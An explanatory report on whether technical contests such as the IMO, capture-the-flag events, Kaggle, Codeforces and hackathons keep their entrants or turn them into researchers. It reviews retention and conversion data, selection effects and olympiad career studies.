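# Do competitions create lasting research communities or just one-time entrants?

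## What would count as a lasting community?

A technical contest sets many people or teams the same problem, scores their answers by a common rule and ranks them. Such contests run in mathematics, computer security, data science, robotics and most branches of machine learning, and entrants range from schoolchildren to professional research groups. Organisers usually want good answers, and many also want to find talented people. The first aim in the International Mathematical Olympiad's *General Regulations* (2025) is "to discover, encourage and challenge mathematically gifted young people". *Observations From an Online Security Competition and Its Implications on Crowdsourced Security* (2022) names the US National Security Agency, Google and Facebook among the organisations that run hacking contests to find recruits. Whether these people stay is harder to establish, because "staying" has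 several meanings and the answer depends on which group one counts.

### Five kinds of contest

Olympiads are exams for school pupils, and the IMO is the oldest international one. Each invited country sends up to six contestants, usually chosen through a national olympiad. They must be no older than about twenty and must have been at school the previous December. The contest is held once a year and consists of six problems over two days. Normally no more than half the contestants win medals, in a gold, silver and bronze ratio of about 1:2:3, so roughly one in twelve wins gold. The 2026 contest in Shanghai had a record 666 contestants in 117 teams, according to *Team USA Takes Second Place at 67th IMO* (2026), a notice from the Mathematical Association of America, which organises the US team.

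Capture-the-flag contests, or CTFs, test skill in computer security. Players earn points by finding hidden strings, called flags, for example by breaking into a deliberately flawed program, cracking a weak cipher or searching a corrupted file. *CTF Events* (Janse van Rensburg and Baker, 2021), a report for the European Union's cybersecurity agency, counted 879 contests on the CTFtime community calendar between January 2015 and early December 2020, or nearly three a week. More than 73% ran online, and the great majority were open to anyone. The well-known contests return every year, but players can enter others in between. CTFtime lists four that began on the same Friday in March 2026, three of them with 33, 69 and 98 teams. Winners get gadgets, cash or an invitation to a more select event. At Pwn2Own, where players attack real commercial software, prizes have reached $80,000. The contest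 at the DEF CON hacker conference carries enormous prestige but offers little of monetary value.

Kaggle is the largest platform for online data science contests. A company or research group posts data and a measure of success, anyone with an account may submit predictions or code, and software scores the entries against answers hidden from entrants. *Kaggle Chronicles* (Bönisch and Losaria, 2025) traces the site to 2010 and gives medals, recognition and prize money as the motives for competing. Medals count toward lifetime ranks (Expert, Master, Grandmaster) that members display as professional credentials. New contests open throughout the year. *Stranded Credentials* (Yao, 2026) counts 197,561 users across 214 medal contests with deadlines between 2018 and 2025, excluding the last quarter of 2022. In 73% of cases, they competed alone.

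In robotics challenges, teams build a machine that does a physical job, such as playing football or driving across a desert. The teams come from schools, universities and companies, and need months of work, a workshop and money for parts. Some challenges are annual leagues. RoboCup has held robot football tournaments since 1997, and the American charity FIRST runs a yearly season for school teams; trophies are the main reward in both. Governments have also offered large prizes for a single goal. DARPA, the US defence research agency, offered $1 million in 2004 for a driverless vehicle that could cross part of the Mojave Desert. No vehicle finished. DARPA repeated the race in 2005 and paid $2 million to a team from Stanford University.

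A shared task is a research contest in which teams build systems for the same problem, with the same data and scoring, and usually report at a workshop. Nissim, Abzianidze and colleagues, in *Sharing Is Caring*, call shared tasks "indisputably drivers of progress and interest" in language processing. Many entrants are university groups. Of the 30 teams that submitted to the contest described in *StanceEval 2026* (2026), which was about software that judges whether a text is for or against something, 14 were academic and 4 came from industry. Many shared tasks return every year with new data. Teams compete less for money than for a place in the ranking and a publication, and those that don't win can often publish too. The *Submission Instructions* for CLEF, a large European family of shared tasks on search and language, require all participants to write up their systems.

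### Coming back, joining the field, and the field itself

A "lasting community" can mean three different outcomes. The first is retention, the share of entrants or submitters who take part again in a later contest or edition. An entrant here is anyone who registers, and a submitter is an entrant who hands in at least one solution, system or report. The second is conversion, the share of participants who later study, work or publish in the field that the contest serves. The third is whether the field keeps its own meetings, datasets and journals even as its members change, which can't be measured from any one person's record.

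A contest can do well on one of these and badly on another. The IMO has poor retention by design. One member of the 2026 US team was competing for the fourth time, a remarkable record, but the school rule makes every contestant ineligible within a few years, and many leave sooner because they don't win one of the six places again. Leaving doesn't show that they have lost interest in mathematics, and an olympiad could lose every contestant after one year even if most of them went on to mathematics departments.

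A CTF that is open to professionals may have the opposite record. A security engineer who plays every month for ten years raises the contest's retention but not its recruitment, because she was already in the field when she started. In some fields, returning to a contest is a professional duty. *Practical issues* (Richard, Blum and colleagues, 2024), a chapter of advice for organisers, gives the example of CASP, a recurring contest in predicting the structure of proteins. Specialists treat it as the place to test a method, so a group that wants recognition more or less has to enter. High retention in such a contest is good evidence that a community exists, but it does little to show that the contest brought anyone into it.

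Counting repeat entrants on general platforms can also mislead, because people can return to the platform without returning to the subject. Kaggle has hosted a contest on monitoring fisheries for The Nature Conservancy and another on predicting markets for the trading firm Jane Street. Someone who entered the fisheries contest and then the trading one returned to Kaggle without contributing anything more to fisheries science.

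CLEF is an example of a field keeping its institutions. *Report on the 16th Conference and Labs of the Evaluation Forum* (Carrillo-de-Albornoz, Faggioli et al., 2025) recounts that CLEF began in 2000, added a peer-reviewed conference in 2010 and set up a non-profit association in 2013 to secure its future. Its 2025 meeting had 254 participants, the most so far, but that figure doesn't show how many had attended before. CLEF could continue for decades with doctoral students who each enter twice and then leave research, but its retention and conversion would then both look poor.

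### The denominator

Suppose 1,000 people register for a contest and 200 submit something. Of those 200, 40 enter again the next year and 10 eventually take jobs in the field. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that none of the other 800 ever returns or takes such a job.

| | Number of people | Share of 1,000 entrants | Share of 200 submitters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enter again (retention) | 40 | 4% | 20% |
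| Take a job in the field (conversion) | 10 | 1% | 5% |

The same contest therefore has a retention of 4% and a conversion of 1% among entrants, or 20% and 5% among submitters. An organiser needs the entrant figures to estimate what another thousand registrations would add, and the submitter figures to judge whether people who have done the work want to do more. Mixing the two is misleading. A funder who reads that a contest "attracted 1,000 people, and 20% came back" will think that 200 entrants returned, five times the real number.

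The gap between registering and submitting in this example is ordinary. *TUS-REC2024* (2025) covers a contest in building three-dimensional images from ultrasound scans, and *Overview of the CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* (2026) covers one in classifying chest X-rays. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026) examines a contest for AI agents that diagnose faults in industrial equipment.

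| Source | Registered | Submitted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| *TUS-REC2024* | 43 teams | 6 teams | 14% |
| Patel and colleagues | 149 teams | 24 teams with a score above zero | 16% |
| *Overview of the CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* | 72 teams | 21 teams in the final stage | 29% |
| *StanceEval 2026* | 80 registrations | 30 teams | 38% |

The share of entrants who finish depends on whether one counts teams or people. The 43 ultrasound teams had 101 members, and the 6 teams that submitted had 25, so 14% of teams and 25% of people finished. Larger teams were evidently more likely to finish. Website accounts are an even worse denominator, because people can have one without entering a contest. Kaggle had 13.3 million accounts by May 2023, and one of the busiest sign-up days that Bönisch and Losaria found, with 30,701 new users, coincided with a Google course on generative AI.

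People who drop out also differ from those who stay. In the industrial contest, people already working in industry were 27.8% of the registered pool but supplied 6 of the 11 teams in the full final ranking, while master's and doctoral students were 22.3% of the pool and supplied none. Anyone who followed up only the ranked teams would find many people working in industry, but most of them would already have worked there when they registered.

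### What the contest caused

In the invented example, 10 people took jobs in the field. Suppose 7 of them would have done so without the contest, perhaps because they already liked the subject and were studying it. The contest's causal effect is the difference it made to what people later did, which here is 10 − 7 = 3 people, or 0.3% of entrants and 1.5% of submitters.

The other 7 reflect a selection effect, a difference in outcomes that arises because contests attract or pick people who would have done well anyway. Selection happens twice, when people decide whether to register and when the scoring picks the best of them. The effect can be very large. If one adult in 10,000 works in the field, then entrants, at one in 100, are a hundred times as likely to work there as the general public. That comparison is accurate, but 7 of the 1,000 entrants would have joined the field without the contest,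 so the contest raised their chances by a factor of about 1.4.

People can make the same mistake with medals. Yao found that, before ChatGPT arrived, Kaggle users with one medal less than a year old later placed 10 to 12 percentile points higher than users with none. This makes a recent medal useful to an employer, but it does not show that winning the medal improved anyone, and Yao describes the estimates as associational.

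A contest can also have a negative effect by discouraging people who would otherwise have joined the field. If it convinced 2 such entrants that they had no talent, the net gain would fall from 3 people to 1. Studies that follow only the winners would miss this loss.

The value of adding 3 people depends on the size of the field. In a field of 50, they are a 6% increase. If 5% of workers leave each year, the field loses two or three people annually, so the contest replaces about a year's losses. The newcomers may also do work that nobody was doing, or train later arrivals. In a field of 100,000, 3 people are a 0.003% increase, and 5,000 people leave each year at the same rate. Employers there have many other ways to fill posts, and some of the three may have taken jobs that equally good candidates would otherwise have got. A contest that retains a very small percentage of its entrants can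 therefore be worthwhile for a very small field, while a popular contest may have no visible effect on a large one.

A list of successful alumni cannot show whether a competition drew people into the field or attracted those who would have joined anyway. To find out, the organiser would need to keep the whole registration list, including people who submitted nothing, and ask everyone at the start about their education, present job and plans. Someone would then have to trace all of them years later, preferably through employment or publication records, since people who stayed in the field are more likely to answer a survey about it. The study would also need a comparison group to show what would have happened without the competition. A lottery provides the cleanest one. If 2,000 people apply for 1,000 places and chance decides who gets in, the two groups should differ only in whether they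 got a place. Contests that rank their applicants rarely hold lotteries, so researchers often compare people just above and just below a cutoff, which isolates the effect of the award and not that of taking part.

Small numbers are a problem for even the best design. Suppose the lottery were held and the result matched the example, with 10 of the 1,000 admitted applicants and 7 of the 1,000 rejected ones in the field five years later. A gap of 3 would be very weak evidence of a real effect, because chance alone would typically produce gaps of about 4. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 1% and 0.7% at the usual significance level, a study would need close to 15,000 people in each group.

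## Do people who enter Kaggle and other online contests come back?

Contest websites log every entry, so repeat entry should be easier to count there than at an olympiad or a robotics challenge. Kaggle publishes its log in an archive called Meta Kaggle, but no published study appears to report what share of Kaggle entrants compete only once. The available figures suggest that a small group competes for years and that most people enter very few contests.

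### What brings people back to Kaggle

*The ASHRAE Great Energy Predictor III competition* (Miller, Arjunan and colleagues, 2020) describes a typical online contest. ASHRAE, a professional society for heating and cooling engineers, wanted better predictions of how much energy buildings use. Entrants downloaded hourly meter readings from 2016 and wrote software to predict the readings for 2017 and 2018. They could submit twice a day for almost eleven weeks. Kaggle immediately scored each submission against the 2017 readings and posted the result on a public leaderboard. It hid the 2018 scores until the contest closed, then released them as the private leaderboard and used them to pick the winners.

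Without hidden scores, people could win by adjusting their predictions until the public score happened to rise. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues, 2019) compared the public and final rankings in more than 100 Kaggle contests and found little evidence that this tuning had distorted the results much.

The public leaderboard gives entrants a good reason to keep submitting to the same contest, but not to enter another. The 3,614 teams in the energy contest made 39,403 submissions, or about 11 each. *A community-powered search of machine learning strategy space* (Bratholm, Gerrard and colleagues, 2020) describes a 2019 contest on predicting the magnetic properties of molecules, in which 2,700 teams averaged about 18 submissions and the second-place team made 167. The 18.7 million submissions in Kaggle's archive are therefore good evidence of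 persistence within a contest, but very weak evidence of whether entrants return for another.

Medals are the main reason to enter again. Two medals of any colour earn a member the rank of Expert. A Master needs one gold and two more medals of at least silver, and a Grandmaster needs five golds, one of them won alone. These ranks last for life and appear with the member's username across the site. A member who is one medal short of a rank has an obvious reason to try another contest, but this incentive ends at Grandmaster, the highest rank.

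Kaggle also has a points ranking in which members slide down if they stop competing. Yao gives the formula for the points from one result:

(100,000 / √team size) × rank^(−0.75) × log₁₀(1 + log₁₀(number of teams)) × e^(−t/500)

Here t is the number of days since the deadline. A person who wins a 1,000-team contest alone starts with about 60,000 points and has 29,000 left after a year and 14,000 after two. But members see this ranking only on profile pages and a separate leaderboard, so it is less prominent than the permanent reward, even though it is the one that depends on returning.

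Other features bring people back to the site but not to a contest. *KGTorrent* (2021), a dataset of code from Kaggle, lists separate medal ladders for competitions, notebooks, datasets and discussion. A member can rise on the discussion ladder by writing popular forum posts, without ever submitting a prediction. Notebooks are documents of code and explanation that other members can run and build on. Entrants in the energy contest shared 415 of them.

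The forums also help people find teammates. In *Who Benefits from Looking-for-Team Forums?* (2026), Bi and Wei studied 671 people who posted in Kaggle's team-seeking threads in 2023, and 89.3% of them held one of the two lowest ranks. Experts averaged 3.3 replies each, against about 1.4 for people in those two ranks. Even so, newcomers finished on a team of two or more in 41.0% of cases, against 34.7% for higher ranks, a gap that could be due to chance. Bi and Wei didn't look at whether people who found a team were more likely to enter again.

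Low retention in recruiting contests may be a sign that they worked, because a winner who gets a job has less reason to enter again. Kaggle has run some contests in which the reward was a job interview with the sponsor, and *AI Competitions and Benchmarks* (2023), a guide for organisers, lists a smaller platform, bitgrit, that combines contests with recruiting.

### Accounts and entrants

Kaggle has grown rapidly when measured by registered accounts. Bönisch and Losaria date the millionth registration to June 2017. The total had reached 4.2 million by March 2020 and tripled during the pandemic, when many people were at home and wanted something to study. In 2025, Bönisch and Losaria expected it to reach 30 million by mid-2026.

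They also looked for days on which sign-ups rose far above the average of a 90-day window, and then for an event within two days of each spike. These are five of the twenty they list:

| Date | Event | New accounts that day | 90-day daily average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 April 2011 | Heritage Health Prize (contest) | 889 | 30 |
| 26 December 2013 | Packing Santa's Sleigh (contest) | 1,578 | 192 |
| 8 March 2017 | Kaggle joins Google | 3,353 | 1,215 |
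| 10 October 2023 | AI Village capture-the-flag contest | 18,685 | 12,046 |
| 31 March 2025 | Google course on generative AI | 30,701 | 17,176 |

In Kaggle's early years, a single contest could multiply a day's sign-ups by eight or even thirty. The three listed days with the most sign-ups all came in 2024 and 2025, and none coincided with a contest. Two fell at the start of a Google course and one at the time of a tutorial on Google's Gemma models. Some of these matches may be coincidences, since Bönisch and Losaria found the events with the help of web searches and ChatGPT. But the change makes sense, because Kaggle now offers lessons, datasets and free computing time, and people need an account to use much of it.

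Far fewer people enter the medal contests. The 214 that Yao studied drew 197,561 people over nearly eight years, which is 1.5% of the accounts that existed in May 2023 and a smaller share of today's. That count excludes many kinds of contest, including the thousands that teachers and clubs run on Kaggle for free. But the whole archive has only 9.5 million team memberships in 11,930 contests since 2010. Kaggle has well over 13 million accounts, so the average account has entered less than one contest of any kind.

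### How many contests does one person enter?

In the best available count, also from Yao, 197,561 people made 444,698 entries, an average of 2.25 each. Everyone in the study needed a final rank, so the count includes submitters and their teammates but not people who registered and did nothing.

It is hard to tell from an average of 2.25 contests per person how many people came back. The average would be 2.25 if three quarters of them had entered two contests and the rest three, in which case everyone returned. It would also be 2.25 if 90% had entered once and the other 10% had entered 13 or 14 times, in which case only a tenth returned. But since everyone entered at least once, an average of 2.25 means that at most 31% can have entered five or more of these contests, and at most 14% ten or more.

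Yao comes closer to measuring a retention rate by comparing two periods. The table shows how many of the people who competed between 2018 and September 2022 competed again between 2023 and 2025.

| Medals won in the first period | Competed again in the second |
|---|---|
| None | 7.8% |
| 1 or 2 | 24.6% |
| 3 to 5 | 39.3% |
| 6 or more | 56.6% |

The 7.8% probably underestimates the share of people without medals who ever enter a second contest. Someone who entered ten contests in 2019 and then stopped counts as having left, as does someone who came back only for a type of contest that Yao excludes. The second period also began just after ChatGPT came out, and AI tools may have changed who wanted to compete. Still, the table shows that most people were gone a few years later, and that those who competed in both periods were very active, making 28% of all the entries.

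Medals may keep people on Kaggle, but the table doesn't show that they do. Nobody can win six medals without entering at least six contests, so the bottom row contains only people who were already in the habit of entering. They were also better at it, and people tend to keep doing what they are good at. A fairer test would compare people who narrowly won their first medal with people who narrowly missed one. The public archive has the data for that comparison, but nobody seems to have published it.

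Some of Kaggle's regulars seem to move from subject to subject. Bratholm and colleagues profile the five prize-winning teams and the twelfth-placed team from the molecule contest. Three of the six had competed on Kaggle before, and two of those three had no expertise in chemistry. The three teams new to Kaggle all had some. Six teams out of 2,700 prove little, but the split suggests that a contest of this kind attracts Kaggle's regulars for three months, along with some specialists interested in the problem. ASHRAE's 2019 contest also drew mostly on people from outside the organiser's own community. ASHRAE had held its first two energy contests in 1993 and 1994, with more than 150 participants in the first and 47 submissions in the second, and then none for 25 years, so most of the 4,370 people who took part in 2019 were not part of a community it had built up. An organiser who wants to keep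 such participants has to give them a way to stay involved after the deadline.

### Does a Kaggle record lead to a job?

Much of the evidence that Kaggle helps careers consists of stories about people who did well and were then hired. In the molecule contest, 19 of the 21 members of the six profiled teams appear on the resulting paper with an employer or university, among them Bosch, eBay Korea and the insurer BNP Paribas Cardif. The paper doesn't specify whether they joined these organizations before or after the contest, so their affiliations don't show that it helped them get hired. The members of the fourth-placed team appear to have been colleagues at one company and probably had their jobs first. No one knows what the members of the other 2,694 teams went on to do.

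Surveys are a little better, because they include people who didn't win. Kaggle surveyed its members every year from 2017 to 2022 and asked about their jobs and pay. But people who had left the site were unlikely to answer, and a single questionnaire can't establish whether the contests or the job came first.

Yao's study is the most rigorous of those discussed here, but it covers only how well a Kaggle record predicts later results, which is half of the question. Of the 10% of entrants in each contest with the highest rank on the site, 31.8% finish in the contest's top tenth, compared with 13.9% of all entrants. Medals less than a year old account for at least 95% of what medals can predict, yet in 26% of entries by ranked members since 2023, every medal behind the rank was older than that. Doing well in another Kaggle contest is different from doing well at work, and Yao has no data on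 employers, so it remains unknown whether a medal helps anyone get hired.

### People who stop competing on Codeforces

Codeforces is a website where people compete to solve puzzles by writing short programs within a time limit. Each competitor has a rating that rises and falls with their results, as in chess. *Behavioral Differences Between Active and Inactive Users in Competitive Programming* (Ruhan, Naeem and colleagues, 2026) compares people who stop competing with people of similar skill who continue.

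The researchers drew 26,000 names from the site's list of rated users and kept accounts with at least five rated contests, at least one correct solution and a rating below 2400, which left 6,927. They then dropped 888 accounts because the download had missed part of their history. The remaining checks removed only a few of the strongest players. Finally, they limited the comparison to people whose rating had never reached 1500, a middling level, because people who get that far may leave for other reasons. Of the remaining 4,329 accounts, 3,421 had submitted a solution in the 90 days before 23 June 2026 and counted as active. The other 908, or 21%, counted as inactive.

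Both groups had entered a median of 13 rated contests, and their best ratings were almost identical.

| Median | Active | Inactive |
|---|---|---|
| Problems solved per contest entered | 7.80 | 5.95 |
| Share of attempts accepted | 49.0% | 46.2% |
| Share accepted, mathematics problems | 50.0% | 46.4% |
| Share accepted, data-structure problems | 43.6% | 39.7% |

The largest of these differences, on mathematics problems, has a rank-biserial correlation of −0.16. This means that a randomly chosen inactive account has a lower score than a randomly chosen active one about 58% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. Ruhan and colleagues found no reliable difference in how long people took to solve a problem, how often they went back to problems they had failed during a contest, or how well they did after a contest that had lowered their rating. The last result is weak evidence against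 the idea that people quit because they can't recover from a bad contest.

Ruhan and colleagues then trained two standard statistical models to tell the groups apart using eight such measures, and tested them on accounts that were not used in training. The models had AUCs of 0.596 and 0.611. The AUC is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen inactive account as more likely to be inactive than a randomly chosen active one, so random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. The scores stayed between 0.58 and 0.66 with different definitions of inactivity, stricter data cleaning and matching on account age. The models did about as well using only what people had done up to three months before their last submission, so the small difference between the groups was there before people stopped. The scores are still too low for an organiser to use the models to identify people who are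 about to leave.

When Ruhan and colleagues checked again in November 2026, 296 of the 908 people labelled inactive, about a third, had submitted something since June. They had returned to the site but not necessarily to contests, since a submission can be private practice. Retention figures based on a few months of inactivity are therefore likely to exaggerate how many people leave for good.

Ruhan and colleagues studied only people who had entered at least five contests, so their data can't give the share of one-time entrants. The 79% who were still active had already come back at least four times. Going by the average of 2.25 contests per person on Kaggle, the same requirement would exclude at least 69% of the people Yao counted there. The 19,073 Codeforces accounts that failed the study's entry conditions can't be treated as people who gave up early, since some had only just joined and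 others may have failed a different condition. The study shows that it is hard to predict when an established competitor will stop, but it doesn't explain why newcomers don't return after their first contest, which is the bigger loss for anyone trying to recruit.

### Designers who stay but rarely compete

The T-shirt company Threadless has run weekly design contests since 2001. Members submit designs, other members rate them from zero to five stars, and the company prints a few of the favourites and pays the designers. In *Competition and Collaboration in Crowdsourcing Communities*, Riedl, Grad and Lettl (2024) analysed 511 of these contests over ten years, with 74,525 designers and 154,086 designs.

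On Threadless, an average of 42 contests, or most of a year, passed between a designer's first and last appearance. The average designer took part in 9.1 of them, nearly always by rating other people's work, and submitted to only 1.5. Designers thus tended to stay in the community but seldom entered again. Everyone in the data had submitted at least one design, so an average of 1.5 means that at least roughly half of them submitted to a single contest.

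Both descriptions are correct. Threadless printed only three to six designs a week from about 300, so most people who stayed had little chance of winning, and rating designs was an easy way to stay involved. The difference between the two descriptions matters for Kaggle too, because a contest with few repeat entrants may still have an audience that learns from it. Nobody has published a similar count of the people who read Kaggle's forums and share notebooks between contests.

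Riedl and colleagues also studied who took part again the following week. Better designers were more likely to return, as were people whose latest design had scored well. Some competitors gave rivals zero stars to improve their own chances. The ratings were anonymous, but Riedl and colleagues could estimate this sabotage by comparing how the same person rated in weeks with and without a design of their own in the running. Among the weakest fifth of designers, receiving one standard deviation more sabotage went with a 16% lower likelihood of taking part the next week. Among the strongest fifth, it went with a 12% higher likelihood. Riedl and colleagues suggest that strong designers enjoy a fierce contest and take the attacks as a sign that others see them as a threat, but that is a guess about motives, and the estimates don't prove that the sabotage caused anyone to stay or leave. If it did,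 harsh competition would keep experts and drive out beginners, which would be bad for a contest meant to bring in new people.

### What happens to hackathon projects

A hackathon is an event, often lasting a weekend, at which teams build and present a prototype. AI safety groups also run them. Researchers can check whether teams continue their work afterward, because many list their projects on the website Devpost and keep their code in public on GitHub, which records every later change.

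A study in *The 2nd Workshop on Hacking and Making at Time-Bounded Events* (2019) looked at 73 North American hackathons. It found that 11.5% of the projects had at least one code change after the organisers announced the winners. Among projects with a public GitHub link, the figure was 21.2%. The highest rate for a single event was 32.4%, at Purdue University, and eight events had no continued projects.

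The 11.5% figure is too low because it counts every project without public code as abandoned. The 21.2% figure is the better estimate for projects with public code, although teams that publish their code may be more motivated than the rest. Both figures use a loose definition of continuing, since fixing one typo the next morning is enough. Few of these projects can have become lasting software.

Teams may also continue to use their code elsewhere. *The Secret Life of Hackathon Code* (2021), which covers 22,183 Devpost projects, notes that earlier research mostly looked for new work in the project's original repository or studied hackathons inside companies. A team that started again in a new repository would then look as if it had given up. The same study found that only about 9% of the pieces of code in hackathon projects were written during the event. Most of a typical project was existing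 code, which makes it less surprising that teams abandon the result.

None of this measures retention or conversion, because people can keep entering contests or move into the field after their project ends. A student who drops a weekend prototype on Monday may enter five more hackathons and then take a software job, and a project may survive because one member, already a professional, needed the tool anyway. To find out which is more common, researchers would have to track participants by name from one event to the next instead of tracking the code.

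## How many olympiad medallists become researchers?

The IMO publishes every contestant's name, country and score, so researchers can trace former contestants decades later. About 22% of those who competed between 1981 and 2000 earned a doctorate in mathematics. The share was higher among those with better scores and reached almost 40% among gold medallists.

### How pupils reach the IMO

*Finding Young Einsteins* (Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang, 2024) describes how the United States picks its olympiad team of six. Pupils start with the American Mathematics Competitions, and those in the top percentiles take a harder exam. The 500 best scorers in that exam sit the USA Mathematical Olympiad, and organisers then choose the team through further tests and training camps. The paper also notes that the number of pupils entering the first stage varies greatly between countries. About 18 million enter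 Brazil's olympiad for public schools, while elsewhere only small groups of enthusiasts take part.

Studies of IMO contestants don't follow the far larger number of pupils who are eliminated in the early rounds. Lyu (2025), in *Young Math Talents in the U.S*, studied award winners at the level below the IMO, the USA Mathematical Olympiad. Of the 172 for whom Lyu assembled education and career records, 91 (53%) had a PhD in a field related to mathematics. The share among all award winners is probably lower, because people with doctorates are easier to trace.

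Since most contestants compete at the IMO only once, the useful measure here is conversion, not retention.

### What became of 4,710 contestants

In *Invisible Geniuses* (2020), Agarwal and Gaule followed all 4,710 people who competed from 1981 to 2000. They looked up each person in the Mathematics Genealogy Project, a volunteer-run record of more than 200,000 mathematicians and their doctorates, and in MathSciNet, a database of mathematical publications. They also searched the web for the current jobs of the 2,272 medallists. Because they started from the full list of contestants, their percentages include people who left mathematics.

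About a third of those with a mathematics PhD earned it at one of the world's ten top-ranked departments. Around 1% of all contestants later spoke at the International Congress of Mathematicians, a high honour, and 0.2% won the Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics. The table breaks down the doctorates by medal, with group sizes estimated from the paper's percentages.

| Result at the IMO | Contestants | With a mathematics PhD | Share |
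|---|---|---|---|
| Gold medal | about 380 | 145 | 38% |
| Silver or bronze medal | about 1,890 | 520 | 27% |
| No medal | about 2,440 | about 370 | 15% |
| All | 4,710 | about 1,040 | 22% |

About 29% of medallists earned a doctorate in mathematics, and even most gold medallists did not. Among contestants from the same country and year, each extra point on the 42-point exam was associated with a roughly one-percentage-point higher chance of a PhD. Points on the hardest problems predicted later success better than points on the easy ones. All of this could be a selection effect.

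Agarwal and Gaule also report that an IMO gold medallist is fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal as a PhD graduate from a top-ten mathematics department. That figure covers only the 145 gold medallists who earned a mathematics PhD, compared with 9,049 people who earned theirs at the top-ten departments between 1990 and 2010. If it included all 380 or so gold medallists, the ratio would be about 19. Both ratios depend on only about nine Fields medallists in the whole sample. The prize also has an age limit of 40, which favours people who start early. Still, the link is hard to dismiss, and it continued in 2026, when two of the four Fields medallists, Yu Deng and Jacob Tsimerman, were former IMO gold medallists (IMO, 2026).

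### Differences between subjects

Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang extended this work to the olympiads in physics, chemistry, informatics (computer science) and biology. They took the top 100 scorers in each of the five contests in 2000 and searched thesis databases, university websites and LinkedIn for their doctorates. Of these 500 people, 58% had a PhD, compared with about 1% of the US population. They also listed the winners of 126 major science prizes between 2010 and 2023. Former olympiad participants had won 107 of the 2,124 awards, or 5%.

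| Olympiad | Top 100 scorers of 2000 with a PhD | Major prizes won by former participants |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 65% | about 88 |
| Physics | 66% | 9 |
| Chemistry | 66% | 1 |
| Biology | 48% | 0 |
| Informatics | 46% | 10 |

The low doctorate rate in informatics probably reflects the good jobs programmers can get without one. Biology's rate may be low because medallists choose medicine, and a medical degree is not a PhD. The paper tests neither explanation. The biology and informatics olympiads began only around 1990, so few of their alumni are old enough to have won a major prize. A recent start can't explain the result for chemistry, which has had an olympiad since 1968. The paper suggests that mathematics contests may test abilities that matter more in research, or may find stronger people because more pupils enter. IMO alumni won 11 of their prizes outside mathematics, which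 is some evidence that the contest identifies more than mathematical talent.

The 58% here and the 22% in the earlier study are compatible because they measure different things. The 22% is the share of all IMO contestants, including the half who won no medal, who earned a PhD in mathematics, while the 58% is the share of top scorers in five subjects who earned a PhD in any field. In mathematics, the top 100 in 2000 were roughly the gold and silver medallists, and going by the first table, perhaps a third of them earn a mathematics PhD. If so, most of the gap between that and 65% must come from doctorates in other subjects, such as physics or computer science, and from a more thorough search.

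About one IMO gold medallist in 56 has won a major science prize, compared with about one in 4,100 undergraduate alumni of ten leading universities. A revised version of the study, Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang (2025), gives a higher figure for gold medallists, 3 in 100, and reports that olympiad medallists won 10% of the most prestigious prizes. The results therefore seem to depend on which prizes are counted. Agarwal and Gaule are affiliated with a fund for olympiad medallists, so they have an interest in showing that medals are a good signal, but their counts come from public records.

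An olympiad medal can be a very strong sign that someone will become a scientist, even though most future scientists never win one. In the 2024 data, 95% of major prizes, and 87% of those in mathematics, went to people who had never competed in the relevant olympiads. Gullich, Barth and colleagues (2025) reviewed research on exceptional performers in many fields and found that top performance in youth is associated with intensive practice in one discipline and fast early progress, while world-class performance in adulthood is associated with practice in several disciplines and slower early progress. Many people who later do excellent research therefore probably don't stand out in teenage contests.

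### Contestants from poorer countries

Contestants from low-income countries score about 3 points higher at the IMO than those from high-income countries, but they are much less likely to become mathematicians. Agarwal and Gaule report that, among contestants with equal scores, those from low-income countries are less likely to earn a mathematics PhD by 16 percentage points (15.2 in their table). Among contestants from high-income countries, 26% earn one. The gap is about as large as the expected difference between two contestants whose scores are 14 points apart.

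Agarwal and Gaule's estimates also imply that contestants from low-income countries produce about 29% fewer mathematics publications and receive about 43% fewer citations than contestants from high-income countries with the same scores. The paper reports these gaps as 34% and 56%, which are differences in logarithms.

The authors consider several explanations. Pupils in poorer countries may compete more to get into a good university than out of love for mathematics. They may also train harder for the exam, so that the same score reflects less ability, although rich countries generally have better training camps and materials. Or the obstacles may come after the competition, because local universities are weak and medallists short of money may need a job that pays sooner.

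Some evidence supports these later obstacles. In VoxEU's *Invisible geniuses*, a column about the same research, Agarwal and Gaule report that contestants from poorer countries are less likely to take a PhD at home and no more likely to take one abroad. Rates at home are lower where local research and training in mathematics are weak. *Why U.S. Immigration Barriers Matter for the Global Advancement of Science* (2021), which draws on a survey of IMO medallists, identifies the cost of study as a key barrier to going abroad, especially for people from developing countries. Neither finding rules out that contestants from poorer countries are less interested in a mathematics PhD, since someone who wants to be an engineer won't apply for one at home or abroad.

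Counting only mathematics PhDs may also exaggerate how many people are lost to research. Among the top scorers of 2000, 53% of those from low- and lower-middle-income countries had a doctorate in some subject, against 64% from high-income countries. That gap, about a sixth, is proportionally far smaller than the gap in mathematics PhDs. Some of the people missing from mathematics have gone into other research. Condia, a news site that looked into the careers of Nigeria's former IMO contestants, mentions two with doctorates in engineering, one in aerospace and one in acoustics. But Agarwal and Gaule found no sign that medallists from low-income countries were more likely to hold academic posts outside mathematics, so a change of subject probably explains only part of the gap.

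In *Career paths of the International Mathematics Olympiad (IMO) medalists*, Yuret (2024) searched for 2,785 medallists from 1986 to 2005 and found that their chance of becoming an academic mathematician did not depend on their home country's income. Agarwal and Gaule, by contrast, estimate that medallists from low-income countries are 11 percentage points less likely to hold such a job than medallists with the same score from high-income countries. The two samples share 15 years of contests, so the disagreement may come from how the studies group countries or adjust for scores. Both find that people from richer countries do better on measures of research output.

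### Girls and the IMO

The European Girls' Mathematical Olympiad (EGMO) began in 2012 to encourage more girls to compete. Girls typically make up only 10–15% of contestants at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), according to EGMO 2027's *About EGMO*. *Career Paths of European Girls' Mathematical Olympiad (EGMO) Medalists* (2026) compares each EGMO medallist with similar boys who took part in the IMO. The girls were less likely to choose mathematics as their first degree, complete a PhD or publish. Among girls who had also competed at the IMO, however, none of these gaps was statistically significant.

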